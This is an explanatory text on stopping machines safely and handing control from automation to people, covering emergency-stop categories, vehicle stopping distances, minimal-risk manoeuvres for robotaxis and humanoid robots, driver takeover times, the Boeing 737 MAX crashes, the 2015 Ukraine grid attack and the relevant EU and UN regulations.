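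*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that stopping a physical action halfway creates its own risks, so factory engineers should define an approved way to end the action early. They should then test it by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points during its work. The timing should be random because engineers who only stop a robot arm between boxes won't discover that it drops a box when stopped mid-lift.

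### Three stop categories

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the actuators' power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes the definitions. The last column applies them to a robot arm swinging a box through the air.

| Category | Power to the actuators | Effect on the arm |
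|---|---|---|
| 0 | cut immediately | The motors go dead, and mechanical brakes have to catch the arm |
| 1 | kept on until the machine has stopped, then cut | The motors slow the arm down, the brakes engage and the power goes off |
| 2 | kept on throughout | The motors slow the arm down and hold it in place |

According to *Emergency stop considerations*, part of a JVL motor manual, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the arm powered, so a software fault could still set it moving.

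A machine can take longer to stop if its power is cut at once than if its motor brakes it first. A heavy saw blade may spin for a minute without power, whereas its motor could brake it in a few seconds. But a category 1 stop works only if the motor and its electronics respond to the command to brake. A common safeguard is a timer that cuts the power after a fixed period, whether or not the machine has stopped. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* lists such a timed function as the equivalent of category 1.

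Besides choosing a category, the designer has to decide which equipment keeps running after the stop, because neither category determines what happens to the box. If the arm holds the box with a vacuum gripper and the stop also switches off the vacuum pump, the box falls, and from one metre up it reaches the floor in under half a second.

### What an emergency stop must do

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, sets requirements for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It must not create additional hazards or impair other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of someone who is trapped. ISO also treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, never a substitute for them. If a roller pulls in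 a worker's sleeve at one metre per second and a colleague takes two seconds to reach the button, the roller's surface will have moved two metres before the stop is triggered.

An emergency stop button must be red, on a yellow background where practicable. It should carry no text, according to *ISO13850*, a guide to the standard by the switch manufacturer IDEC, because people may hesitate over words they cannot read. A hand-operated button should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. A worker may press the button on a portable control panel that is not connected, so at least one emergency stop must remain permanently available on the machine. The design must also keep people from confusing inactive buttons with active ones, for instance by covering the inactive ones or lighting up the active ones.

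By default, each emergency stop button stops the whole machine. The designer may divide a linked production line into sections if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. For example, halting a conveyor that runs through an oven could set the goods inside on fire. But workers must then be able to tell which section each button stops, and most people cannot work that out in an emergency unless it is obvious from where they stand.

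### From the button to the motor

In a typical wired emergency stop, a small current constantly flows through the button. Pressing the button forces its contacts apart and interrupts the current. A safety relay, a simple switching device, detects the interruption and opens the contactors, the heavy switches that supply power to the motor. For a category 1 stop, the relay first signals the motor to brake and opens the contactors after a delay. Springs then close the mechanical brakes, which need power only to open.

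This wiring is fail-safe against the most common faults. If a wire breaks, a plug comes loose or the supply fails, the current stops and so does the machine. If the button had to send a current to stop the machine, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody pressed the button and the machine kept running. A short circuit can defeat the fail-safe wiring by letting current bypass the button's open contacts, so many safety relays send test pulses through the wires to detect short circuits.

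Redundancy lets the stop work despite faults that would otherwise disable it. The button has two sets of contacts on separate circuits, and two contactors are wired in series in the motor's supply, so either can cut the power. If one contactor welds shut, the other still stops the motor, and the relay blocks the next start because the two contactors are no longer in the same state.

Suppose a stop button has two circuits, either of which can stop the machine, and each fails to open once in 1,000 presses. If the failures are independent, both circuits fail together once in a million presses. But if 5 per cent of the failures have a cause that affects both circuits, such as a forklift crushing the cable they share, the stop fails about once in 20,000 presses. Running the two circuits through separately routed cables may then prevent more failures than adding a third circuit to the shared cable.

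Engineers grade the reliability of such a circuit by its performance level, from a (lowest) to e. An emergency stop needs at least level c. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, chose level d for the robot's safety controller, which means between 0.1 and 1 dangerous failures per million hours. A warehouse with 150 robots running around the clock would have between one such failure every seven or eight years and one a year. A failure would cause harm only if somebody needed the stop before anyone found the fault.

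A pressed emergency stop button stays down until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it must not restart the machine; restarting takes a separate command. The instructions must also tell users to inspect the machine, before releasing the button, to find out why someone pressed it. If several people work in the danger zone, IDEC suggests a button that each of them can lock with their own padlock, so that nobody can reset it while a colleague is still inside.

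### The distance a vehicle needs to stop

A vehicle keeps going after someone commands it to stop. With v for its speed, t for the delay before the brakes take effect and b for the braking deceleration, the stopping distance is

s = v × t + v² / (2 × b)

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, needs 60 metres to stop. It covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and 50 metres while braking. If a remote operator sends the command and the network adds one second of delay, the vehicle travels another 20 metres before braking and needs 80 metres in total.

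Without the extra second of network delay, the vehicle would stop just before hitting an obstacle 60 metres away. Instead, it starts to brake with only 30 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. To stop within 60 metres despite the delay, it would have to drive no faster than about 60 km/h.

| Speed | Stopping distance with 0.5 s delay | With one more second | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
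| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 5.6 m | 10.6 m | 89% |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 17.5 m | 27.5 m | 57% |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 60 m | 80 m | 33% |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 127.5 m | 157.5 m | 24% |

The delay increases stopping distance by the largest proportion at low speeds, where remote control might seem harmless. A delivery robot in a pedestrian zone needs almost twice the distance to stop that it would need without the delay.

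The network may also fail completely, so that the stop command never arrives. The usual remedy is a watchdog, an onboard timer that triggers a stop if regular messages fail to arrive. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle at 20 metres per second covers at most 6 metres before the watchdog reacts. But the watchdog also stops the vehicle whenever a gap in radio coverage lasts longer than the limit, wherever the vehicle is.

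### Minimal-risk manoeuvres

An automated car that can't continue its trip has to reach a minimal-risk condition, usually a standstill in the least dangerous place available. The movement that gets it there is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre. If the cameras have failed, the car may only be able to brake in a straight line. With working lane detection it can follow a bend while it slows down, and with a clear view to the side and behind it can pull onto the hard shoulder. Reaching the safest place to stop therefore tends to require the most working equipment, which a faulty car may not have.

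UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires such a manoeuvre when the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so that traffic behind has time to react. At first the car had to stop in its own lane, but an amendment adopted in 2022 also allows it to change lanes to reach a safer place.

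Moving to a safer place can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Staying put would have been much safer, but the software could select the right response only if it detected that she was under the car.

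Staying put can also cause problems when many cars do it at once, because other drivers can steer around one stationary car but dozens can hold up a fire engine. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some of them first requested confirmation from remote staff. The requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions while they waited.

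### Robots that balance

A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts its power, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, said at a trade fair in 2025 that humanoid robots lacked even the basic "easy big red button" (Tech Briefs, *Safety in Motion*, 2025).

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that early versions of the company's robot Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over whenever it lost communication with the controller. The watchdog principle, which stops a machine when communication fails, is sound for a conveyor belt but created a new hazard for Digit. The company then moved a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled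 halt before the power is cut, even if communication fails. Every Digit in customers' facilities still worked behind barriers.

Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. When its sensors detect a person, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. A seated robot has little height to fall from, so its power can go off safely.

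Sitting down takes time, though. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed engineers commonly assume, would come 3.2 metres closer. The robot would have to detect them from further away than that, which is difficult at a blind corner. It may also be holding a load of up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms). A promotional video cannot establish how often the manoeuvre works in time. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged robots remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled ones.

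Existing standards do not fully cover robots that actively balance. According to the engineering association IEEE (2025), most robot standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stand securely without power. The British standards body BSI says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balancing robots, the one for industrial robots omits the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to factories.

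A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close this gap. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft open to expert comments, according to ISO's *Robotics*. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The draft covers robots with legs or balancing wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so humanoids in shops or homes will need other rules.

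### A simple controller in reserve

Testing cannot show that a complex control program will never make a dangerous mistake. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which does not depend on such proof. A complex controller runs the system in normal operation. A second controller performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A decision module continually checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from its present state, and switches to it before the system reaches a state where it could not.

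For example, suppose a car's simple controller can only brake in a straight line, with the same half-second delay and the same deceleration as before. At 20 metres per second, it needs 60 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 metres between checks. The complex controller may therefore keep control as long as the road ahead is clear for at least 62 metres. If the gap is shorter, the simple controller brakes, whatever the reason the complex controller failed to, so nobody needs to have foreseen the bug.

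The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. On ice, the car might decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared and need 210 metres to stop, so a switch at 62 metres would come far too late. If both controllers rely on the same camera and it misses a pedestrian, the decision module calculates that the road is clear and does not intervene. A separate sensor and a separate computer reduce this risk at extra cost. A cautious decision module also intervenes often. In dense traffic, where gaps of 62 metres are rare, the car would keep braking unnecessarily unless the calculation included the speed of the car in front.

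Digit's on-board safety controller works similarly, stepping in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. But keeping a two-legged robot upright while it sits down with a heavy box is harder than braking a car in a straight line. If the robot needs its complex software to balance, a fault in that software can also prevent a safe stop.

### Why people hesitate to press the button

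ISO requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing one. In practice people do, and Herrmann points out that the prospect of a costly interruption and a slow restart deters them.

It can be rational for a worker to hesitate before stopping a machine. Suppose a stop costs €20,000 in lost production and the accident she fears would cost €1 million. On purely financial grounds, stopping is worthwhile only if she thinks an accident is at least 2 per cent likely. If an easier restart cut the cost of a stop to €200, the threshold would fall to 0.02 per cent. Human injuries ought to count for far more than these sums, but the worker may also expect blame for every needless stop and no credit for preventing an accident.

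Such hesitation worsened the fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people in July 1988. Two neighbouring platforms that shared a pipeline with Piper Alpha kept producing after the first explosion, and their oil helped to feed the fire. A shutdown would have been expensive and the restart slow, and the platforms' managers were reluctant to order one without approval from the shore.

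Herrmann instead proposes a temporary pause, for example for the braking assistant in trucks. Either the person or the system can end the pause without a restart procedure. Toyota's assembly lines use a related idea. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, but the line keeps running until the end of the current work step and stops only if nobody has solved the problem by then.

Automatic resumption is a good idea for the braking assistant because people lose its protection if they forget to end a pause. A metal press, however, could injure a worker if a timer restarted it while their hand was still inside. A pause on such a machine should end only when someone has checked that the danger zone is empty. The machine also needs an emergency stop, which a pause cannot replace, and the two controls should be far enough apart that nobody confuses them.

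### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Annex III of the regulation distinguishes three kinds of stop for machines.

- Normal stop. Every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete standstill, and stop commands take priority over start commands. Once the machine or its dangerous functions have stopped, the power to the actuators concerned must go off.

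- Operational stop. If the work requires the actuators to keep their power, as in a category 2 stop, the control system must monitor the standstill and maintain it.

- Emergency stop. The device must be easy to see and quick to reach, and must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Releasing it may only permit a restart, not cause one. Hand-held machines are exempt, and so are machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

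When machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running.

Most of this repeats the old Directive, but the rule on wireless control has changed. The Directive required a machine to stop automatically whenever it did not receive correct signals. The Regulation instead requires that a failed connection not lead to a hazardous situation, which allows a balancing robot to sit down first, or a vehicle to leave a railway crossing before it stops.

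The Regulation also covers self-driving mobile machines, such as automated tractors. If such a machine has a remote supervisor, the supervisor must be able to stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its working area, directly or through cameras.

Manufacturers usually show that they comply by following European standards that the Commission has recognised. The German standards body DIN lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard, but it is currently due about a year and a half after the Regulation begins to apply. Until then, a manufacturer of humanoid robots has to show through its own risk assessment that its robot can stop without falling on anyone.

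## Switching to manual control

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a power company cannot leave a city without power while it repairs its computers. In such cases a person has to take over the machine's work, starting from whatever state the machine has left. A driver who takes the wheel at 100 km/h has to deal with the car's current speed and lane position, and perhaps a lorry alongside that she has not yet noticed.

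### The steps of a takeover

Suppose an automated car sounds an alert before roadworks while the driver is reading on her phone. Her takeover has five steps.

1. Noticing. She hears the alert and looks up.

2. Understanding. She sees that her lane ends and that a car is coming up on her left.

3. Deciding. She chooses to brake and let the other car pass before she changes lanes.

4. Moving. She drops the phone, grips the wheel and puts her foot on the pedal.

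5. Stabilising. She brakes, steers and corrects until the car runs steadily under her control.

The steps overlap, and drivers may well have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that drivers take about equally long to get their hands and feet ready in very different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Hands on the wheel are therefore weak evidence that a driver is ready. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the alert to the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. This measure still leaves out most of the fifth step.

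### Who starts the takeover

In *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) classify transfers of control by whether they are necessary, who starts them and who is in control afterwards. Three of their six types put the driver in control. She may take over because she wants to drive, or because she has seen a danger that the car is not handling. The car may also hand control to her, usually with an alert.

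A driver who wants to drive a mountain road for pleasure can wait for a quiet moment and look around before switching to manual control. But if the sensors miss a mattress in the lane, she gets no alert and can take over only if she happens to be watching the road.

Lu and colleagues describe what drivers are doing, regardless of what the rules expect of them. Two people may use the same assistant on the same road, one watching the traffic and the other asleep. Official levels of automation put both in the same category, although only the one watching could respond to an obstacle such as a mattress in the road.

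### How the machine lets go

A plant operator usually takes over by switching a selector from "auto" to "manual". On an older panel, the selector physically disconnects the controller from the valve it controls. On a computer screen, the selector only sends a command to the control software, so it may not work if the software has crashed or an intruder controls it.

A car has to infer the driver's intention from how she uses the steering wheel and pedals. She may switch the automation off with her knee if a light touch on the wheel is enough, but a high threshold forces her to turn the wheel hard in an emergency. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, requires a threshold that combines force with duration and takes into account whether the driver is attentive. A firm turn of the wheel can then override the automation sooner if she is watching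 the road than if she is reaching for a bottle on the back seat. If she brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down but keeps steering, and prompts her to take over.

Switching to manual can itself cause a jolt. Suppose a controller holds the steam valve of a heated tank 40 per cent open while the manual dial is still set to 10 per cent. When the operator selects manual, the valve closes to 10 per cent and the tank starts to cool, just as she is trying to find out what is wrong. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the manual setting follows the automatic command while the automation is running. The operator then takes over at 40 per cent, and the valve moves only when she moves it.

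The return to automatic control can cause a jolt too. Many industrial controllers add a correction, I, to the rule from the heating example:

u = K × (T − M) + I

The term I grows as long as the measurement stays below the target, which removes small errors that the simple rule would leave. Suppose the operator is holding the valve at 60 per cent, K is 10 per cent per degree and the tank is 2 degrees too cold. If the term I kept growing during manual control, it could reach several hundred per cent, and the valve would open fully when the operator switched back to automatic control. The controller therefore keeps resetting I during manual control to the value that makes its command match the operator's, here 60 − 10 × 2 = 40 per cent. Its first automatic command is then 10 × 2 + 40 = 60 per cent, so the valve does not move.

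When a driver takes over in a bend, the car's steering motor may still be holding the wheel turned. If the motor cuts out at once, the car runs wide. Engineers can make the motor's force fade over a second or so, during which the driver and the motor steer together, but a slow fade hinders the driver if she has to swerve.

Matching the commands does not help a person who doesn't know what the automation was compensating for. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines over the Pacific. The autopilot countered the resulting roll by turning the control wheel far to the left. When the captain switched the autopilot off, he did not keep up that correction. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet, but he recovered it and everyone survived.

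Finally, both sides have to agree on who is in control. Pilots do this aloud, one saying "I have control" and the other confirming it. A car needs an equally clear signal, based on the measured state of the steering and brakes, because a signal based only on a command can mislead, as the light at Three Mile Island did. The worst outcome is a partial switch, in which the driver's braking cancels the speed control and she assumes the car is still steering. Regulation No. 157 also guards against the reverse mistake. When the driver takes over, the car may not switch to a lesser form of continuous assistance she hasn't asked for, although it may reduce its steering support gradually.

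### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres in that time. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

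Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives a fair idea of what slows people down.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Long instead of short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s |
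| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |

Each of the last three rows is based on only a handful of experiments. The time budget, in the second row, is the time between the alert and when the car reaches its limit. Drivers who had more time took longer to take over, so these figures reflect both how fast people can take over and how fast they choose to. Drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency.

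A newer analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, differs on two points. It finds that alerts reduce takeover time by 64.7 per cent, a far larger effect than half a second, and that heavier traffic makes takeovers faster. Perhaps traffic can either slow or speed up a takeover, since it gives a driver more to check but also more reason to hurry.

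Average takeover times are a poor guide for designers because a few people take much longer than the rest. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, 26 drivers in a simulator at Southampton University needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses typical of such data. About 2 per cent of takeovers would start more than 7 seconds after the alert, a common time limit in experiments. A driver who got two alerts a week would miss that limit about twice a year.

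One extra second in the time budget can let a driver stop before hitting an obstacle. In the experiments for *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, drivers had either 4 or 5 seconds to take over at speeds of up to 100 km/h. If a driver at 100 km/h has 4 seconds and brakes after Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.72 seconds, she is 36 metres from the obstacle when she starts braking. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 48 metres, so she hits it at about 51 km/h unless she steers around it. With 5 seconds, she has 63 metres and can stop.

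Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend budgets between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the situation. On average, the recommended budget exceeded the takeover time by 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need at that moment and add a buffer. They also warn against alerting the driver too early, because a driver who sees no reason for the alert may take it for a false alarm. One study they review found that a 7-second budget was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

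A sleeping driver has to be woken before she can take over. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car whose seat reclines to 45 degrees so that the driver can sleep. To wake her, the car raises the backrest, plays a spoken request and sounds a tone every five seconds. The tone becomes continuous after 25 seconds, and the car stops after 30.

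Most laboratory figures are probably too favourable. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times at 100 km/h, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. The participants were expecting the next request and had barely had time to lose track of the road, whereas a real driver may get her first request after an hour on the motorway. In Zhang and colleagues' table, one earlier takeover alone seems to make the next one a second faster.

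### Steady driving takes longer

A driver who reacts within three seconds may still drive badly for half a minute. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph (113 km/h). The automation switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases the drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to hold their lane steadily again, and a car at that speed covers more than a kilometre in that time.

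After about ten seconds, drivers steered more steadily if the switch to manual control had come at the fixed time. Merat and colleagues conclude that people take over better when they expect to. This is plausible, but the other switches were deliberately timed for when drivers weren't looking at the road, so either distraction or surprise could explain the difference.

Pampel, Large and colleagues (2019), in *Getting the driver back into the loop*, gave 16 drivers 5 or 50 seconds' notice of a takeover that was not urgent. With the longer notice, drivers controlled their speed better over the next minute and were more aware of what mattered on the road. Drivers who had not been playing an engaging game were worse at keeping to their lane during the first ten seconds than those who had. Boredom may leave people less ready to act than a game does, though 16 drivers are too few to establish this.

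A good takeover depends on more than knowing what is going on. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) concludes that spare mental capacity and mental load affect takeover quality more than situation awareness alone. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of which drivers collide, working memory was the best predictor of success, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A clear display can show a driver that her lane is ending, but she still has to remember the car behind her while she decides where to go.

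### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on process plants by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people become worse at taking over as automation improves. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators then mainly watch the machine, which people do badly. They also lose practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than before.

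*Autonomy Degradation Workspace* (Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg) cites reviews from 2012 and 2018 that found Bainbridge's ironies of automation still applied. The 2018 review noted that aviation had nevertheless become safer, because the industry had learned to live with problems it could not solve.

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed roughly one double step in six during the first half-hour and one in four during the second. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments which found that more automation brings larger losses when it fails. The meta-analysis calls this the lumberjack hypothesis, because a taller tree falls harder. Engineers say that a person who has lost track of the process is out of the loop.

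Lost skill is a separate problem, since even a fully alert person may have forgotten what to do. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument. Practising only the hand movements would therefore leave much of the lost skill unpractised.

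Skill can fade within months. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without computer assistance, before and after the clinics introduced a program that marks suspicious growths. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

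To avoid sudden handovers, Nylin and colleagues propose that the automation request a decision from the person early and then continue operating. In their example, an automated air traffic system detects that two aircraft are on course to pass less than the required five nautical miles apart. The shortest detour would take one of them too close to the neighbouring sector. That sector's controller would probably agree, but the system is not authorised to contact them. It therefore presents the choice to its own controller while there is still time to turn. She can phone her colleague or pick the longer detour, and the system carries out her decision. Nylin and colleagues played through the example with scripted aircraft, so nobody has yet shown that controllers decide better this way. The idea also depends on the system detecting its own limits, which the system in the next case did not do.

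### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used only one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly read high, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds.

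A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches if the sensor still read high. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, had no effect on MCAS. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain that the software existed.

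Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react correctly within four seconds. A test pilot in the company's simulator had once taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board later criticised Boeing for testing the unwanted stabiliser movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

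On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX bound for Jakarta faced the same fault and took over successfully, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the power to the stabiliser motor with the two cut-out switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times but did not use the cut-out switches. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board.

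In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew identified the right switches less than a minute after MCAS first activated. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down hard, and the engines were still at take-off thrust. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches cut off the automatic commands but left the pilots their electric trim. Boeing had changed the switches on the MAX so that either one disabled both the automatic commands and the electric trim. This left the pilots with a wheel beside their seats that moves the stabiliser through cables.

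The pilots could not turn the trim wheel far enough. The captain was pulling on the column to hold the nose up, which deflected the elevators at the back of the stabiliser and created an air load that resisted the stabiliser movement they needed. This load grows with the square of the airspeed. At 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, it is about 85 per cent higher than at 250 knots, and the aircraft was soon flying faster still. Older 737 manuals described a technique in which the pilots let the nose drop briefly to relieve the load, turn the wheel and then pull up again. This loses height, and the aircraft had only a few thousand feet.

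The crew apparently switched the power back on to use the electric trim. They made two short corrections, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Flying slower, or using the electric trim for longer before cutting its power, would have made the wheel easier to turn, but a pilot would have needed to know this in advance. Regulators grounded the MAX for about twenty months. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can correct with the column alone.

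### The attack on Ukraine's power grid

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine saw the cursor on a control-room screen move by itself and open circuit breakers. Intruders had sent infected e-mail attachments months earlier, stolen passwords and learned how the control system worked. They attacked three regional power companies within about half an hour and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

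The intruders also tried to stop the operators from taking over. They locked the operators out of their computers and wiped some of the machines. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so that even a working control room could not have closed the breakers. Automated calls jammed a telephone line that customers used to report the outage.

The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within one to six hours. This worked because the breakers had manual controls that did not depend on the network, and the companies had staff who knew how to use them. But months later the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to do on site what they had previously done from a screen.

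How long such a recovery takes depends on the number of crews. If 30 substations are out and each takes 40 minutes, including the drive, ten crews finish in two hours and three crews need nearly seven. A company that has cut its field staff because the control room does everything may have manual controls that still work but that nobody can reach in time.

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy urged operators of industrial plants to practise and maintain the ability to run them by hand. The agencies also advised operators to routinely test backups, standby systems, fail-safe mechanisms and the ability to run parts of a network separately. In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies published guidance on AI in such plants, warning that staff who rely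 on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

Switching to manual control depends heavily on workers' memory. When ransomware disabled the computers of the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, several plants switched to manual operation, and some retired workers came back to help because they still knew the old procedures.

### Taking over from a distance

If a car has no driver, someone may have to take over from a control room. Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues interviewed 13 safety experts at a large exhibition centre in Birmingham and collected 105 situations in which an automated vehicle there might need remote help (*Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*).

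In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes over the network. In remote assistance, she answers a question or suggests a path, and the car controls its own movements. Remote assistance tolerates delay much better, because a delay only postpones the answer. In remote driving, if the car moves at 36 km/h and the picture and the command each take 0.15 seconds, the car travels 1.5 metres before the operator sees it start to drift, and another 1.5 metres before her correction reaches it. Because she sees no effect at first, she tends to turn the wheel further, and the car then swings too far the other way.

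She also senses less than a driver in the car would. Cameras may leave blind spots and make distances harder to judge, and she can't feel the road or the braking. Above all, she may have been dealing with a different car on a different street ten seconds earlier, so she starts the second step of the takeover with no knowledge of the situation.

Remote assistance is economically attractive mainly because one operator can serve many cars, but this works only while requests are rare and independent. Suppose 100 cars each need help once every two hours, at random times, and a request takes a minute on average. One operator would be busy 83 per cent of the time, and because requests bunch together by chance, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of five minutes. A second operator cuts the wait to about 13 seconds. If a power cut then makes all 100 cars ask at the same moment, the two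 operators need 50 minutes to answer them all. Waymo's queue in San Francisco in December 2025 was caused by this kind of surge. A company can prepare for one only with extra staff or with cars that can manage longer without an answer.

### Rules for drivers

The rules depend on whether the car only assists the driver or drives itself. UN Regulation No. 171 covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Under the text published by the European Union, the driver remains responsible, so she must take over when needed, whether or not the car alerts her.

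Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The driver may do other things but must stay available. She can override the system at any time, except that the car may weaken or ignore her input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This exception is similar to the hard protection discussed earlier.

When the car issues a takeover request, it must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens and make the alert more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin its minimal-risk manoeuvre once ten seconds have passed since the request, or at once if there has been a severe failure. Ten seconds is well over the time most drivers need to react, but much less than the 35 to 40 seconds that the drivers studied by Merat and colleagues needed to steer steadily.

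At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and it is unlikely to detect every obstacle reliably from that distance. The United Nations therefore requires the car to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without the driver's help, at any speed at which it operates. The driver takes over for limits that the car can detect early, such as the end of the motorway or worsening weather.

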